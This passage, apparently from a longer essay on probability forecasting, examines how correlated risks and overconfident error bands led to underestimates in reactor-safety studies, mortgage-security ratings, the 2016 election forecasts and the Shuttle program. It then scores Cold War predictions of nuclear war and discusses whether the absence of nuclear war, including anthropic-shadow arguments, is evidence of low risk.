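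The narrow error band also lowers the forecast. Suppose the true rate is as likely to be above 1 in 20,000 as below it. If the band is a factor of five either way, the chance of a melt in 300 reactor-years is a little over 2%. If it is a factor of fifty, the chance is about 9%, because a rate fifty times higher adds far more risk than a rate fifty times lower takes away. Both figures treat the band as a 90% range and assume the log-normal curve that Rasmussen's team used. A forecaster can therefore have the right middle estimate of a small risk and still give too low a probability by being too sure of it.

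### Did the study miss Three Mile Island?

Before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues had noted that the study ranked small leaks, human error and transients (events that force a reactor to shut down) among the important contributors to risk. They complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The accident combined all three, so defenders of the study could say that it had identified the right kind of accident and that regulators had given it too little attention.

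That is a good defence of event trees and fault trees, but not of the study's risk estimate. A history published by the NRC also says that fault trees were good at finding unexpected weak points, but that the odds they produced were realistic only with enough data and imaginative engineers. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes the NRC's response to the Lewis review, which said that the commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable.

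After the accident, the NRC started a programme to estimate the risk from near misses. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 plant reports on events between 1969 and 1979, and kept 169 in which part of the chain leading to a damaged core had occurred. For each, they estimated the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Together, these estimates gave a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per thousand reactor-years, 34 to 90 times Rasmussen's rate for core melts.

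The comparison is weakened because Three Mile Island supplied about half of the new estimate, so the estimate isn't independent of the accident it seems to explain. Without that accident, the rate would still be roughly 17 to 45 times Rasmussen's. But according to the report's preface, the whole figure might be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. If it were a hundred times too high, the corrected rate would be about the same as Rasmussen's. The new estimate also covered severe damage, which is a broader category than a full melt.

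Minarick and Kukielka found that many of the failure rates in the 1975 study agreed with experience to within a factor of ten, and called this reasonable agreement. That is reasonable for a single part, but multiplying three rates that are each three times too low gives a result 27 times too low.

Some in the industry went on defending the figure. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than 4 times too low. Even at four times Rasmussen's rate, the chance of a melt within 300 reactor-years would have been only 6%. If his figure was 12 times too high, the chance was about 1 in 800. The report conceded that the error bands were too narrow by a factor of 13.

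Two years after the accident, *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, compared the prediction with the records of US, foreign and naval reactors, and concluded that the prediction could not be an underestimate. That conclusion depends on which reactors are counted. Naval reactors had run for about 2,000 reactor-years by 1978, and including them raises the predicted chance of at least one melt from 1.5% to 11%. Lewis and colleagues had doubted that the naval record applied to power stations.

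No American light-water reactor has melted since 1979, which fits Rasmussen's figure better than the earlier record did. A hundred reactors running for forty years make 4,000 reactor-years, and at his rate the chance of at least one melt in that time is only 18%. But the 1979 accident led to new equipment and procedures, so the later record is weak evidence about the reactors he studied. His figure was probably too low for them, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, though one melt is too little evidence to determine by how much.

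### Top-rated mortgage securities

A bank that has made many home loans can pool them and sell claims on the repayments in slices. When borrowers default, the lowest slice takes the first losses, and the top slice loses money only after the lower ones are used up. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, does the same with slices from other pools. Rating agencies gave many top slices their best grade, AAA, which meant a chance of default well under 1% over several years. The reasoning behind that grade was stepwise, because a top slice fails only if many loans fail together.

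Suppose a pool holds five loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if all five default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.05⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million. If a single cause drives all five, they default together and the chance is 1 in 20, even though each loan is as risky as before.

Real pools lie between the two. Say there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, in which each loan defaults 32% of the time, and that otherwise each defaults 2% of the time. Each loan still has a 5% chance overall:

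0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.05

But the chance that all five default is now

0.1 × 0.32⁵ + 0.9 × 0.02⁵ = 0.00034

or about 1 in 3,000, which is a thousand times the independent figure.

Repackaging makes the error larger. A lower slice of such a pool might fail if two or more of the five loans default. By the same arithmetic, that happens about 51% of the time in a slump and 0.4% of the time otherwise, or 5.5% overall. A CDO could then combine five of these slices, each from a different pool, with a top slice that fails only if all five do. An analyst who treats the five as independent would put the chance of that at 1 in 2 million. The right answer is about 1 in 280, because a slump hits every pool at once. The error has grown from a factor of about a thousand to about seven thousand, although the CDO looks more diversified than any one pool.

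House prices fell in 2007, and by the middle of 2008 AAA slices of mortgage pools issued the year before were trading at half their face value, as Heitfield (2017) recounts. Standard and Poor's eventually downgraded $660 billion of the $2.5 trillion of securities that it had rated AAA, about 27%. A downgrade means that the agency no longer stands by its rating, not that the security has defaulted, so the 27% can't be compared directly with the AAA default rate. Write-downs on the CDOs at the centre of the crisis came to about $420 billion, out of $641 billion issued.

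The agencies' models allowed for linked defaults, but defaults are rare, so there was little data to show how strongly they were linked. Small mistakes in the inputs also had large effects on the results for the top slices. In the example above, if borrowers default 60% of the time in a slump instead of 32%, the chance that all five default in a slump rises from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 13, a 23-fold increase.

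The agencies' own staff also overrode their models. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The AAA slices were on average 12.1% larger than an agency's model implied, and the CDOs with larger adjustments did worse afterwards. If the agency had followed its model and its default standards, the AAA slices would on average have received BBB, several grades lower. So part of the failure came from staff departing from the model in the direction their customers preferred. But BBB is still an investment grade, so following the model would have made the ratings less wrong but would not have predicted the collapse.

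### Clinton at 99 percent

In the 2016 general election, forecasters using nearly the same polls gave very different odds. Sam Wang's Princeton Election Consortium gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning. *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* describes Votamatic's model, which used nearly 1,400 state polls and gave her about 88%. FiveThirtyEight, which had given Trump such low odds in the primaries, gave Clinton only about 70%.

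Trump trailed in several states he needed, so he could win the presidency only if a number of upsets happened together. Forecasters disagreed mainly about how closely those upsets were linked. *Epic Fail?*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, gives FiveThirtyEight's election-morning odds for Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, the three states whose results surprised people most. Trump won all three, after being given a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives a 0.8% chance of winning all three. If polling errors were perfectly correlated across the three states, the chance would be 16.5%, the same as his chance in Wisconsin alone.

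He finished with 306 electoral votes, 46 of them from these three states. His other states gave him 260, so winning any one of the three would have brought him to the 270 needed for a majority. The three states were therefore alternative routes, but only if he also carried close states elsewhere, such as Florida. The same polling error that helped him in Florida made an upset in Wisconsin more likely. A forecaster who treated the states as separate contests would have missed this connection.

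Even in a single state, a forecast depends on the assumed size of the polling error. In New Hampshire, HuffPost had Clinton 3.3 points ahead with a margin of error of 4.6 points, which gave her a 92% chance of winning, leaving national trends aside. With a margin of error twice as wide, the same lead would have given her a 76% chance. Errors specific to each state partly cancel in the national total, but an error shared by all the state polls does not, however many polls a model includes.

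Wang had included a shared error but made it too small. In the Princeton Election Consortium's *Looking ahead*, written on election night, he said that he had underestimated it by a factor of five, and that this explained the gap between his 99% and the lower figures elsewhere. The arithmetic supports his explanation. If polling errors follow a bell curve, a 99% chance means that the lead is 2.33 times the typical error. If the typical error is five times as large, the lead is only 0.47 times that error, and the chance falls to 68%, which is close to FiveThirtyEight's forecast.

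Forecasters still disagree about what caused the polls' shared error. Wang suspected that undecided Republicans had returned to their party at the end. AAPOR's *2016 Election Polling Report* (2023), from the professional association of American pollsters, considered whether some pollsters had expected too many African American voters and too few rural white ones because they assumed that turnout would look like 2012. The association tested for such effects and found them small and inconsistent. Forecasters could have allowed for a shared error without knowing its cause, since polls had missed in the same direction before.

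Gelman (2016), in *Election forecasting updating error*, explains that the model he worked on with Pierre-Antoine Kremp included correlations between states. But when they updated the forecast with early-voting tallies, they mistakenly treated those tallies as separate pieces of evidence. The tallies agreed with the polls, and the two together gave what Gelman calls a false feeling of near-certainty.

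Trump's victory was about thirty times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under Wang's. The victory therefore favors FiveThirtyEight's forecast over Wang's much more strongly than the nomination favored 12% over 2%. Novak (2016), in *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times*, agrees that FiveThirtyEight's level of uncertainty was closer to the truth, though the difference was smaller than one might think. FiveThirtyEight also expected Clinton to win.

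### The Shuttle's 1 in 100,000

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He observed that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

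If the risk of loss was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 22%. At 1 in 100,000, it was 0.025%, about 900 times smaller. A single accident was therefore enough to rule out the lower estimate for practical purposes. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The managers' figure does not seem to have come from a list of steps. The launch safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets, and Feynman thought the best modern rockets might have a failure rate somewhat below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that a crewed vehicle's probability of success was necessarily very close to one. Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to one or that it ought to be.

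In a later memoir, Feynman recalled a NASA document that did break the engine into parts, with probabilities such as one in ten million for a burst pipe. He concluded that someone had chosen the figures to add up to 1 in 100,000. If he was right, the total came before the breakdown, as it may have in Silver's forecast. The document also added the probabilities of different failures, so multiplication did not cause the low total.

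### Sorting the causes

Ignoring a common cause produces the largest error when each step is unlikely and the list is long. It can make the estimated chance of five loans all defaulting too low by a factor of 160,000, but that of two coin tosses both landing heads too low by only a factor of two. This explains why the top slices of mortgage pools failed so badly, and why Trump could win three improbable states together. Analysts in both fields knew that failures could be linked, but they chose too small a number for the strength of the link. Once a model includes a common cause, a mistake about its strength is an error in an input.

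Wrong inputs also caused the errors with the control rods, where Rasmussen's team averaged a realistic figure with an absurd one, and with the ratings that analysts adjusted upwards. Lewis and colleagues found the control-rod error by checking the published study, though they complained that it was very hard to follow.

Missing paths are harder to find because they don't appear in the calculation. According to a later NRC reassessment, engineers in 1975 knew less than they did later about leaks through the seals of reactor coolant pumps and about several ways one failure could spread to other systems. The reassessment also described new ways to recover during an accident, so not all the gaps in the 1975 study lowered its figure. John Mueller's list of barriers facing an atomic terrorist may also leave out some paths.

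Splitting an event into parts did not by itself make these numbers worse than a direct guess. Rasmussen's team put the chance of its worst accident, with 3,300 deaths, at about one in a billion per reactor per year. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission had taken a figure of one in a million from its experts for an accident of about that size, a thousand times higher. No accident has tested either figure. But the Shuttle managers guessed directly and did worse than Rasmussen on the evidence available, and their guess had no steps for outsiders to check.

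## What did Cold War forecasters say about nuclear war?

The best-known Cold War forecasts came from philosophers, novelists, strategists and politicians, and hardly any gave a percentage. Their arguments took several forms, which can fail in different ways. Only some forecasters said that war could start in many ways and that one of these would eventually happen. Others said the world had to choose between reform and ruin, projected a trend forward, or added up a small risk over many years or many weapons.

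### Reform or ruin

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the most quoted forecast in his essay "The Future of Mankind", which UnHerd (2021) dates to 1950 and Mueller (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, dates to 1951. Russell wrote that by the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", either human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed into barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government would rule the world and hold all the major weapons.

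Russell's claim puts the combined probability of the three outcomes at about 100% without dividing it among them, so it is not quite a forecast of war. People who thought world government 10% likely and people who thought it 90% likely could both have agreed with it. It does imply that a world without a single government by 2000 would have suffered a catastrophe. The Japan Times (2016) also reads Russell this way, with world government as the only alternative to the other two outcomes.

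Albert Einstein wrote in 1950 that "we are doomed" unless people could soon abolish the mutual fear of military aggression. Mueller (1995) includes the line in a collection of failed predictions about war and peace at the back of *Quiet Cataclysm*. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell wrote that humanity would either "sink into the final coma" or rid the earth of nuclear weapons, and he found it hard to believe that the choice would not come soon.

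Forecasts of this kind hold only if there is no other option. Russell, Einstein and Schell all left out the possibility that rival states would keep their nuclear weapons for decades without using them on each other. The strategist Herman Kahn, who made some gloomy forecasts himself, dismissed Schell's version. In *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, Kahn (1984) listed twelve common assertions that he thought irrelevant, impractical, inaccurate or foolish. The first was that the arms race must stop if mankind is to be redeemed.

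### Many weapons in many hands

In 1960 C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist, told American scientists that they had a duty to warn the public. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, he argued that plutonium was fairly easy to make, so a dozen or more states could build nuclear weapons in perhaps six years. He predicted that if enough states made enough bombs, some would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness", and said the motives didn't matter.

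Snow then described two futures. In one, the great powers would accept some risk and agree to limit nuclear arms, beginning with a token agreement to stop testing. In the other, they would reach no agreement on tests, the arms race would accelerate, and other countries would join it. China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and some bombs would go off within ten. He called this second future a certainty.

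He named three routes to an explosion, but his argument rests mainly on the number of weapons. Suppose each weapon has a chance *q* of going off in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *N* weapons goes off within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*Nn*)

With 10,000 weapons and ten years, the exponent is 100,000. An explosion is then all but certain if *q* is one in 10,000, but the chance is about 1% if *q* is one in ten million. Snow was right that enough weapons make an explosion nearly certain for any fixed *q*, but his ten-year deadline required a value for *q*, and he gave none. Weapons are also not independent, because one country's locks, guards and procedures protect its whole arsenal, and their quality can raise or lower the risk for every weapon at once.

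Like Snow, John F. Kennedy expected the weapons to spread. During the 1960 presidential campaign, he said that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capability by the 1964 election. Before China tested its first bomb, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency predicted that a Chinese bomb would make nuclear war "almost inevitable" (Mueller 2010, *Atomic Obsession*). Mueller also quotes a scientist who said in 1974 that people would have to expect a nuclear explosion to "kill a lot of people" every four or five years. That forecast is unusual because it gives a rate, so anyone can calculate how many explosions it implies for a given period.

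### Many routes to one war

Jimmy Carter made a many-route argument about nuclear war in his farewell address of January 1981. *Four Minutes to Midnight* (Humphrey 1981), a lecture by a British psychologist, quotes his warning that "madness, desperation, greed or miscalculation" could let loose the world's nuclear arsenals. Any of the four would be enough, but they are not independent, since a leader who is desperate in a crisis is also more likely to miscalculate. Adding up their separate probabilities would therefore overstate the danger, though Carter gave no probabilities.

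Kahn examined the routes in more detail. *Some Problems in the Near Future*, from the Hudson Institute, the research group he founded, describes unauthorised behaviour, misunderstood orders, lax discipline, civil wars and coups. He was especially concerned about what he called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". If each side could destroy the other's weapons by striking first, each would have a reason to fire as soon as it suspected the other was about to. A minor crisis or accident could then start a war that neither side wanted.

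This route requires an accident, vulnerable forces on both sides, and at least one government that acts on its fear. Vulnerability is also a step in many of the other routes, because almost any incident is more dangerous when both sides are afraid of losing their weapons. Kahn's remedy was therefore to protect the weapons. An enemy who knows the other side's forces can survive an attack has "no need to be trigger-happy", as he is quoted in an essay published by the Hudson Institute. Protecting the weapons would make many routes less likely at once, which a forecaster who counted each route separately would miss.

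Kahn's own forecasts were conditional. Mueller quotes him as saying it was "most unlikely" that the world could live with an uncontrolled arms race for decades. In 1961 Kahn wrote that without "more serious and sober thought" about strategy, the world would not reach the year 2000, and perhaps not even 1965, without a cataclysm. Kahn worked on strategy for a living, so the forecast also promoted his work. That gives readers some reason to discount it, though it doesn't make it wrong.

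### War as a certainty, and forecasts of peace

Other forecasters predicted war without giving routes or conditions. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, said that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. His reason, in the passage Mueller reprints, was that the international system was too unstable to survive for long. In 1945 Joseph Grew, an American diplomat, had called a war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world".

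In the early 1950s, American officials tried to predict the "moment of maximum danger", when the Soviet Union would judge itself strong enough to launch a surprise attack. After Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950, the head of the US Air Force, Hoyt Vandenberg, put that moment eight months away, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013). He was forecasting when the risk would peak, not that war would break out.

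Some prominent people expected peace, including the historian Arnold Toynbee, who told a reporter in December 1949 that the Cold War would not become a "shooting war" before 2000. Paleo-Future's *No Shooting War Before Year 2000 (1949)* (2008) reproduces the newspaper story. Toynbee thought that a cold war served both sides' aims better, that the West had contained communism in Europe, and that the contest would move to Asia. He said he would be "extremely surprised" if either side began shooting. The story also quotes a weaker claim, that such a war was "not inevitable" within fifty years, so the headline's prediction may be firmer than what he meant.

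Toynbee was less confident by 1950. In a passage in Mueller's collection, he wrote that wars had been following one another "in an ascending order of intensity" and that the Second World War was clearly not the peak. His 1949 forecast rested on what each side stood to gain, while his 1950 forecast extended a trend based largely on the two world wars. The 1949 forecast proved far more accurate. The trend also left out the atomic bomb, which had changed how destructive a third world war would be.

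In 1955 Winston Churchill looked forward to a time when "safety will be the sturdy child of terror", meaning that fear of annihilation would keep both sides from attacking. Like Morgenthau, he gave no date.

RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), an essay by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, reports that most critics of American defence policy shared its supporters' assumption that a general thermonuclear war was "extremely unlikely". Wohlstetter worried that this was complacent, but his account is still evidence that Russell and Snow did not represent expert opinion as a whole.

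### The argument from accumulated risk

Russell returned to the subject in *Has Man a Future?* (1961), where he argued that a nuclear stand-off could not last. He allowed that humanity might get through the next ten years, or even the next hundred, with expedients and luck, but good luck "cannot be expected to last for ever". He thought war was almost certain to come sooner or later so long as separate nations or alliances controlled their own armed forces.

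In mathematical form, let *p* be the chance of nuclear war in any one year. If *p* stays constant and the years are independent, the chance of escaping war for *n* years is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

For any *p* above zero, this shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

Rendall (2022) makes the same case about the present in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*. He answers the objection that war depends on human choices and so isn't a matter of chance. Murder also depends on human choices, he argues, but a city with ten murders a year will almost certainly have another in the next decade unless something drastic changes. He also compares nuclear peace to air travel, where passengers arrive safely mostly because of skill, but no airline can expect never to have a crash.

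The formula gives no date, because the timing depends on the yearly risk. At a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of avoiding nuclear war falls to half after 69 years, and at one in a million, after nearly 700,000 years. Rendall thinks the true figure is closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million, but that still leaves a wide range. The political scientist Joseph Nye, whom Rendall quotes, replied in 1986 that if the argument concerns something like eight thousand years, humanity may by then have other worries and probably colonies in space. At a yearly risk of one in ten thousand, the chance of getting through eight thousand years is about 45%. Rendall accepts that a low enough risk might give people time to solve the problem, or might let some other disaster come first, but he doubts that the Cold War record suggests so much time.

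The assumption that *p* is constant matters even more. If the risk changes, the chance of escape is the product of each year's chance:

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃) × …

If war is not certain in any single year, the chance of escaping it forever is above zero exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite total. Suppose the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year. The yearly risks then add up to 10%, and the chance of escaping forever is about 90%. But a falling risk isn't always enough. If the risk is 1/100 in the first year, 1/101 in the second, 1/102 in the third and so on, the chance of escaping war for *n* years is 99/(99 + *n*), which drops to half after 99 years and tends to zero. An optimist therefore has to show that the risk will fall fast enough for the total to be finite.

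Kahn expected every small war or nuclear accident to create pressure to reform the system, because nations would refuse to live with such accidents. If he was right, the risk of nuclear war would not be independent from year to year, since a scare in one year would make later years safer. This would happen only if the first accidents were small and governments responded by reforming instead of arming further.

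Russell believed that only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could end the danger. But his own book reprints a declaration by scientists from East and West that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons "can never be destroyed", and he warns in it that scientific war might become probable again if loyalty to the world government failed. So a world government would also have some yearly chance of breaking down, and if that chance *p* stayed constant, its failure would be just as inevitable. The argument from accumulated risk therefore can't show that one arrangement is safe and another doomed, only that the size of each yearly risk and how quickly it falls both matter.

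A forecaster may also be unsure what *p* is. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk is 1%, because deterrence is shaky, and that it is practically zero, because deterrence is solid. The chance of lasting peace then tends to 50% over time. Using the average risk of 0.5% in the formula would make that chance tend to zero, because the formula ignores that the soundness of deterrence affects the risk in every year.

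### What the public expected

Before 1963, American pollsters regularly asked people whether they expected another world war. Mueller reports that pollsters largely stopped asking after the Cuban missile crisis and the arms agreements that followed, and that when they did ask, far fewer people were worried. American magazines published more than 400 articles a year on nuclear subjects from 1961 to 1963 and about 120 in 1967.

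Fear of nuclear war rose again around 1980. Humphrey cites British polls from 1980 or 1981 in which nearly half of adults expected nuclear war in their lifetime, and fewer than one in ten thought they and their families would survive one. Rendall cites American surveys from the 1980s in which large minorities thought nuclear war likely within ten years. One psychologist combined people's estimates of the chance of war with their estimates of the chance of dying in it, and got about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. In one study at the University of New Hampshire, 44% of the students put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at 50% or higher.

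These answers are probably weak evidence of the actual risk. Mueller points out that the arsenals grew enormously during the 1970s while fear stayed low, and that fear rose and fell with political tension. People also seem to have rarely acted on these beliefs. At New Hampshire, only 12% of the students were involved in anything directly related to nuclear war, while more than half were involved in other causes. When researchers asked Americans why they had not called nuclear war the country's most important problem, the most common explanation was that it was a worry for the distant future. Some people may also say 50% because they have no idea. In two online surveys in 2018, almost three decades after the Cold War, Americans still put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetime at close to 50%.

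### Which forecasts can be scored?

The table lists the main forecasts with their deadlines, conditions and results.

| Forecast | Deadline | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toynbee, 1949: no East–West shooting war | 2000 | None | Right, apart from limited clashes such as the air battles over Korea |
| Russell, 1950 or 1951: extinction, barbarism or world government | 2000 | Nothing "quite unforeseeable" happens | Wrong |
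| Kennedy, 1960: perhaps 10, 15 or 20 nuclear states | 1964 | None | Too high: five states had tested a bomb |
| Snow, 1960: some bombs go off | 1970 | No test agreement, a faster arms race, more nuclear states | None went off, but the condition was only partly met |
| Kahn, 1961: a cataclysm | 2000, perhaps 1965 | No "more serious and sober thought" | No cataclysm, but the condition is open to dispute |
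| Scientist, 1974: a deadly explosion every four or five years | None needed | None | Wrong: three or four were due by 1991, and there were none |
| Morgenthau, 1979: strategic nuclear war | None | None | Can't be scored |
| Schell, 1982: annihilation or abolition | "Soon" | None | Neither has happened |

Russell's forecast made an exception for the unforeseeable, and UnHerd asks what that could have been. A long stand-off without a major war does not qualify, because Toynbee had forecast one in a newspaper before Russell's essay appeared. Russell's forecast therefore failed even with this exception. It would have been correct if he had listed the stand-off as a fourth possibility.

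A better defence of Snow is that his forecast was conditional, and that governments took roughly the token first step he had asked for. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. Mueller's 2018 article reports Snow's "certainty" without any condition, although Mueller's 2010 book does mention the arms race. Still, the treaty removed no weapons, and the arsenals kept growing. If the number of bombs made an explosion certain, the treaty should not have helped much. But Snow also expected many more states to have nuclear weapons, and that didn't happen.

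The score also depends on what Snow meant by "certainty". If he meant 99% and his condition had held, ten years without an explosion would have been fifty times as likely under a rival forecast of 50% as under his. Kennedy's forecast is also ambiguous, because "capability" might mean having a bomb or being able to build one, and far more countries could have built one than did.

Unlike any of the famous forecasters, the New Hampshire students gave both a date and a probability for nuclear war. The absence of nuclear war by that date was five times as likely under a 50% forecast as under a 90% forecast, so it counts much more against those who said 90%.

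The failures in the table are not all independent. Snow, Kennedy and the CIA director all expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly, or feared what would follow if they did. The spread turned out to be slow, so that one mistake undermined several forecasts.

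## Does the absence of nuclear war prove the forecasts wrong?

Most of the famous Cold War forecasts gave no probability, but we can still work out which yearly risks of nuclear war are consistent with none having happened. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly by testing its first bomb in 1949, and no state has attacked another with nuclear weapons since. If the yearly risk is a constant *p*, the chance of *n* years without nuclear war is again (1 − *p*)^*n*. The Cold War lasted another 42 years after that test, and 77 years had passed by 2026.

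| Yearly risk | Chance of no nuclear war, 1949–1991 | Chance of no nuclear war, 1949–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 93% |
| 1% | 66% | 46% |
| 2% | 43% | 21% |
| 5% | 12% | 2% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.03% |

### Which forecasts the peace counts against

Someone who in 1949 thought yearly nuclear war risks of 1% and 5% equally likely should now put 96% of the weight on 1%. The absence of nuclear war up to 2026 is 24 times as probable under the lower risk. Forecasts of near-certain war fit the record even less well. A 99% chance of nuclear war between 1949 and 2000 works out at about 8.6% a year, and avoiding one until 2000 was 60 times as probable under a yearly risk of 1%.

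The record is much weaker evidence against small risks. It is only twice as probable if the risk was 0.1% a year as if it was 1%, and only slightly more probable still if nuclear war was impossible. So the absence of nuclear war refutes forecasts that it was nearly certain and makes 5% a year hard to defend, but it is consistent with a risk of about 1% a year, which implies a 63% chance of nuclear war within a century.

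Starting the count in 1945 changes little. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, treat the Second World War as the only nuclear war so far. One war in 81 years is a rate of 1.2% a year, but Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so that war may not resemble later ones.

The risk was surely not the same every year, but we can't tell from the record how it varied. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was one in three in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, and 0.5% in every other year. The chance of avoiding nuclear war from 1949 to 2026 would then be 46%, the same as if the risk were 1% every year. A long-run average is also a poor guide to any particular year. Baum and colleagues give the example of the Cleveland Indians, who had won baseball's World Series twice in 114 years, a rate of 1.8% a year. Oddsmakers gave them a one-in-six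 chance for 2018 because they had a good team.

### Would anyone be left to notice?

One objection is that survival can't count as evidence at all. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to look back, so anyone who does look back will find that no such war has happened. This distortion, called observation selection, arises when some outcomes would leave nobody to record them.

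Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the distortion might be. They were mainly concerned with natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives one. Among the histories in which people are still around, the share that contain a catastrophe is

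*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this comes to 9.1%. Survivors who took 9.1% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing from the historical record about the risk of events that would certainly kill everyone.

For nuclear war, *Q* is probably high. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) calls nuclear war a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A post on the forum LessWrong, *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy*, cites estimates that an all-out war today would kill around 70% of the world's population, and adds that even a Cold War exchange would probably have left survivors. The post mainly argues that past survival was partly luck, so understating the danger would not help its case.

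The formula's correction can never exceed 1/*Q*, where *Q* is the chance of surviving. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving a nuclear war, the correction would be at most a factor of 1.11, which would raise an estimate of 1% a year to 1.1%. It is this small because nearly every history that contained a nuclear war would also contain people who knew about it. If a reader instead counts the chance that he himself would have died, and 30% of people survive, the correction is at most 3.3. That is larger, but the record would still be useful evidence.

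Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed even for events that would kill everyone. Suppose the world goes through *n* periods, with a chance *P* of disaster in each and a chance *Q* of surviving each disaster. The probability of surviving them all, with exactly *k* disasters along the way, is

(number of ways to place *k* disasters in *n* periods) × *P*^*k* × (1 − *P*)^(*n*−*k*) × *Q*^*k*

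The last factor does not contain *P*, so it is the same for every candidate value of *P* and cancels out when we compare them. The remaining formula is the one for the probability of getting *k* heads in *n* coin tosses, so the best estimate of *P* is the observed frequency.

The same expression appears, in other symbols, in the paper by Ćirković and colleagues. The dispute is over how to treat survival. Thomas accepts that, among the worlds that survived, the true rate was higher than the observed one. But survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel. In the example above, a world with *P* at 50% and *Q* at 10% has a 55% chance of surviving one period and a 0.25% chance of surviving ten. A world where *P* really is 9.1% has a 43% chance of surviving ten, about 170 times as high. People who have survived ten periods and seen one disaster are therefore much more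 likely to be living in a fairly safe world than in a dangerous world that got lucky.

Thomas thinks the opposite view rests on a misleading comparison with a fishing net. If a net has six-inch holes, catching only big fish is no evidence about how many small fish are in the pond. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small ones. He argues that our existence resembles the second net, because a world with frequent fatal disasters would probably not have lasted this long.

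Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum tested the argument in comments on Rose's (2024) post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. One commenter, trammell, argued that someone evenly divided between a yearly risk of one in two and one of one in ten should, after one safe year, put 36% on the higher risk. They should revise the same beliefs about the chance of rain in the same way after one dry day. Lukas Finnveden objected that if there are two inhabited planets, one rule for reasoning about which observer you are gives 39% instead. He was later convinced by the reply that this difference comes from a separate puzzle about how many people will ever live. Scott Alexander thought a weaker version of the shadow might still hold for someone willing to accept strange assumptions about whom to count as a fellow observer.

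Thomas has the stronger argument, because the factor for survival cancels. But the dispute hardly matters for nuclear war, since most people on either side could use the table above with at most a small adjustment.

### Were the risks overstated?

Mueller draws a stronger conclusion from the absence of nuclear war. He writes of the disasters that people feared from nuclear weapons: "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated."

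The arithmetic allows a position between those two. The chance of going 77 years without a nuclear war is about 1 in 3,300 if the risk is 10% a year, 1 in 52 if it is 5%, and about 1 in 2 if it is 1%. So Mueller's choice is a good argument against anyone who put the risk at several percent a year, but a weak one against someone who put it at 1%.

Mueller's better argument is that after two world wars, a third was the last thing Soviet leaders wanted, and they hoped to gain ground through revolution and subversion instead. The historian Vojtech Mastny, after examining the documents extensively, concluded that nuclear deterrence had been irrelevant because the Soviets had no wish to start a major war. George Kennan, who devised the American policy of containment, took a similar view in 1987. In Mueller's account, the forecasters inferred from what the Soviet Union could do that it was desperate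 to do it. If he is right, many of the routes they feared shared a very unlikely step, a deliberate decision to attack.

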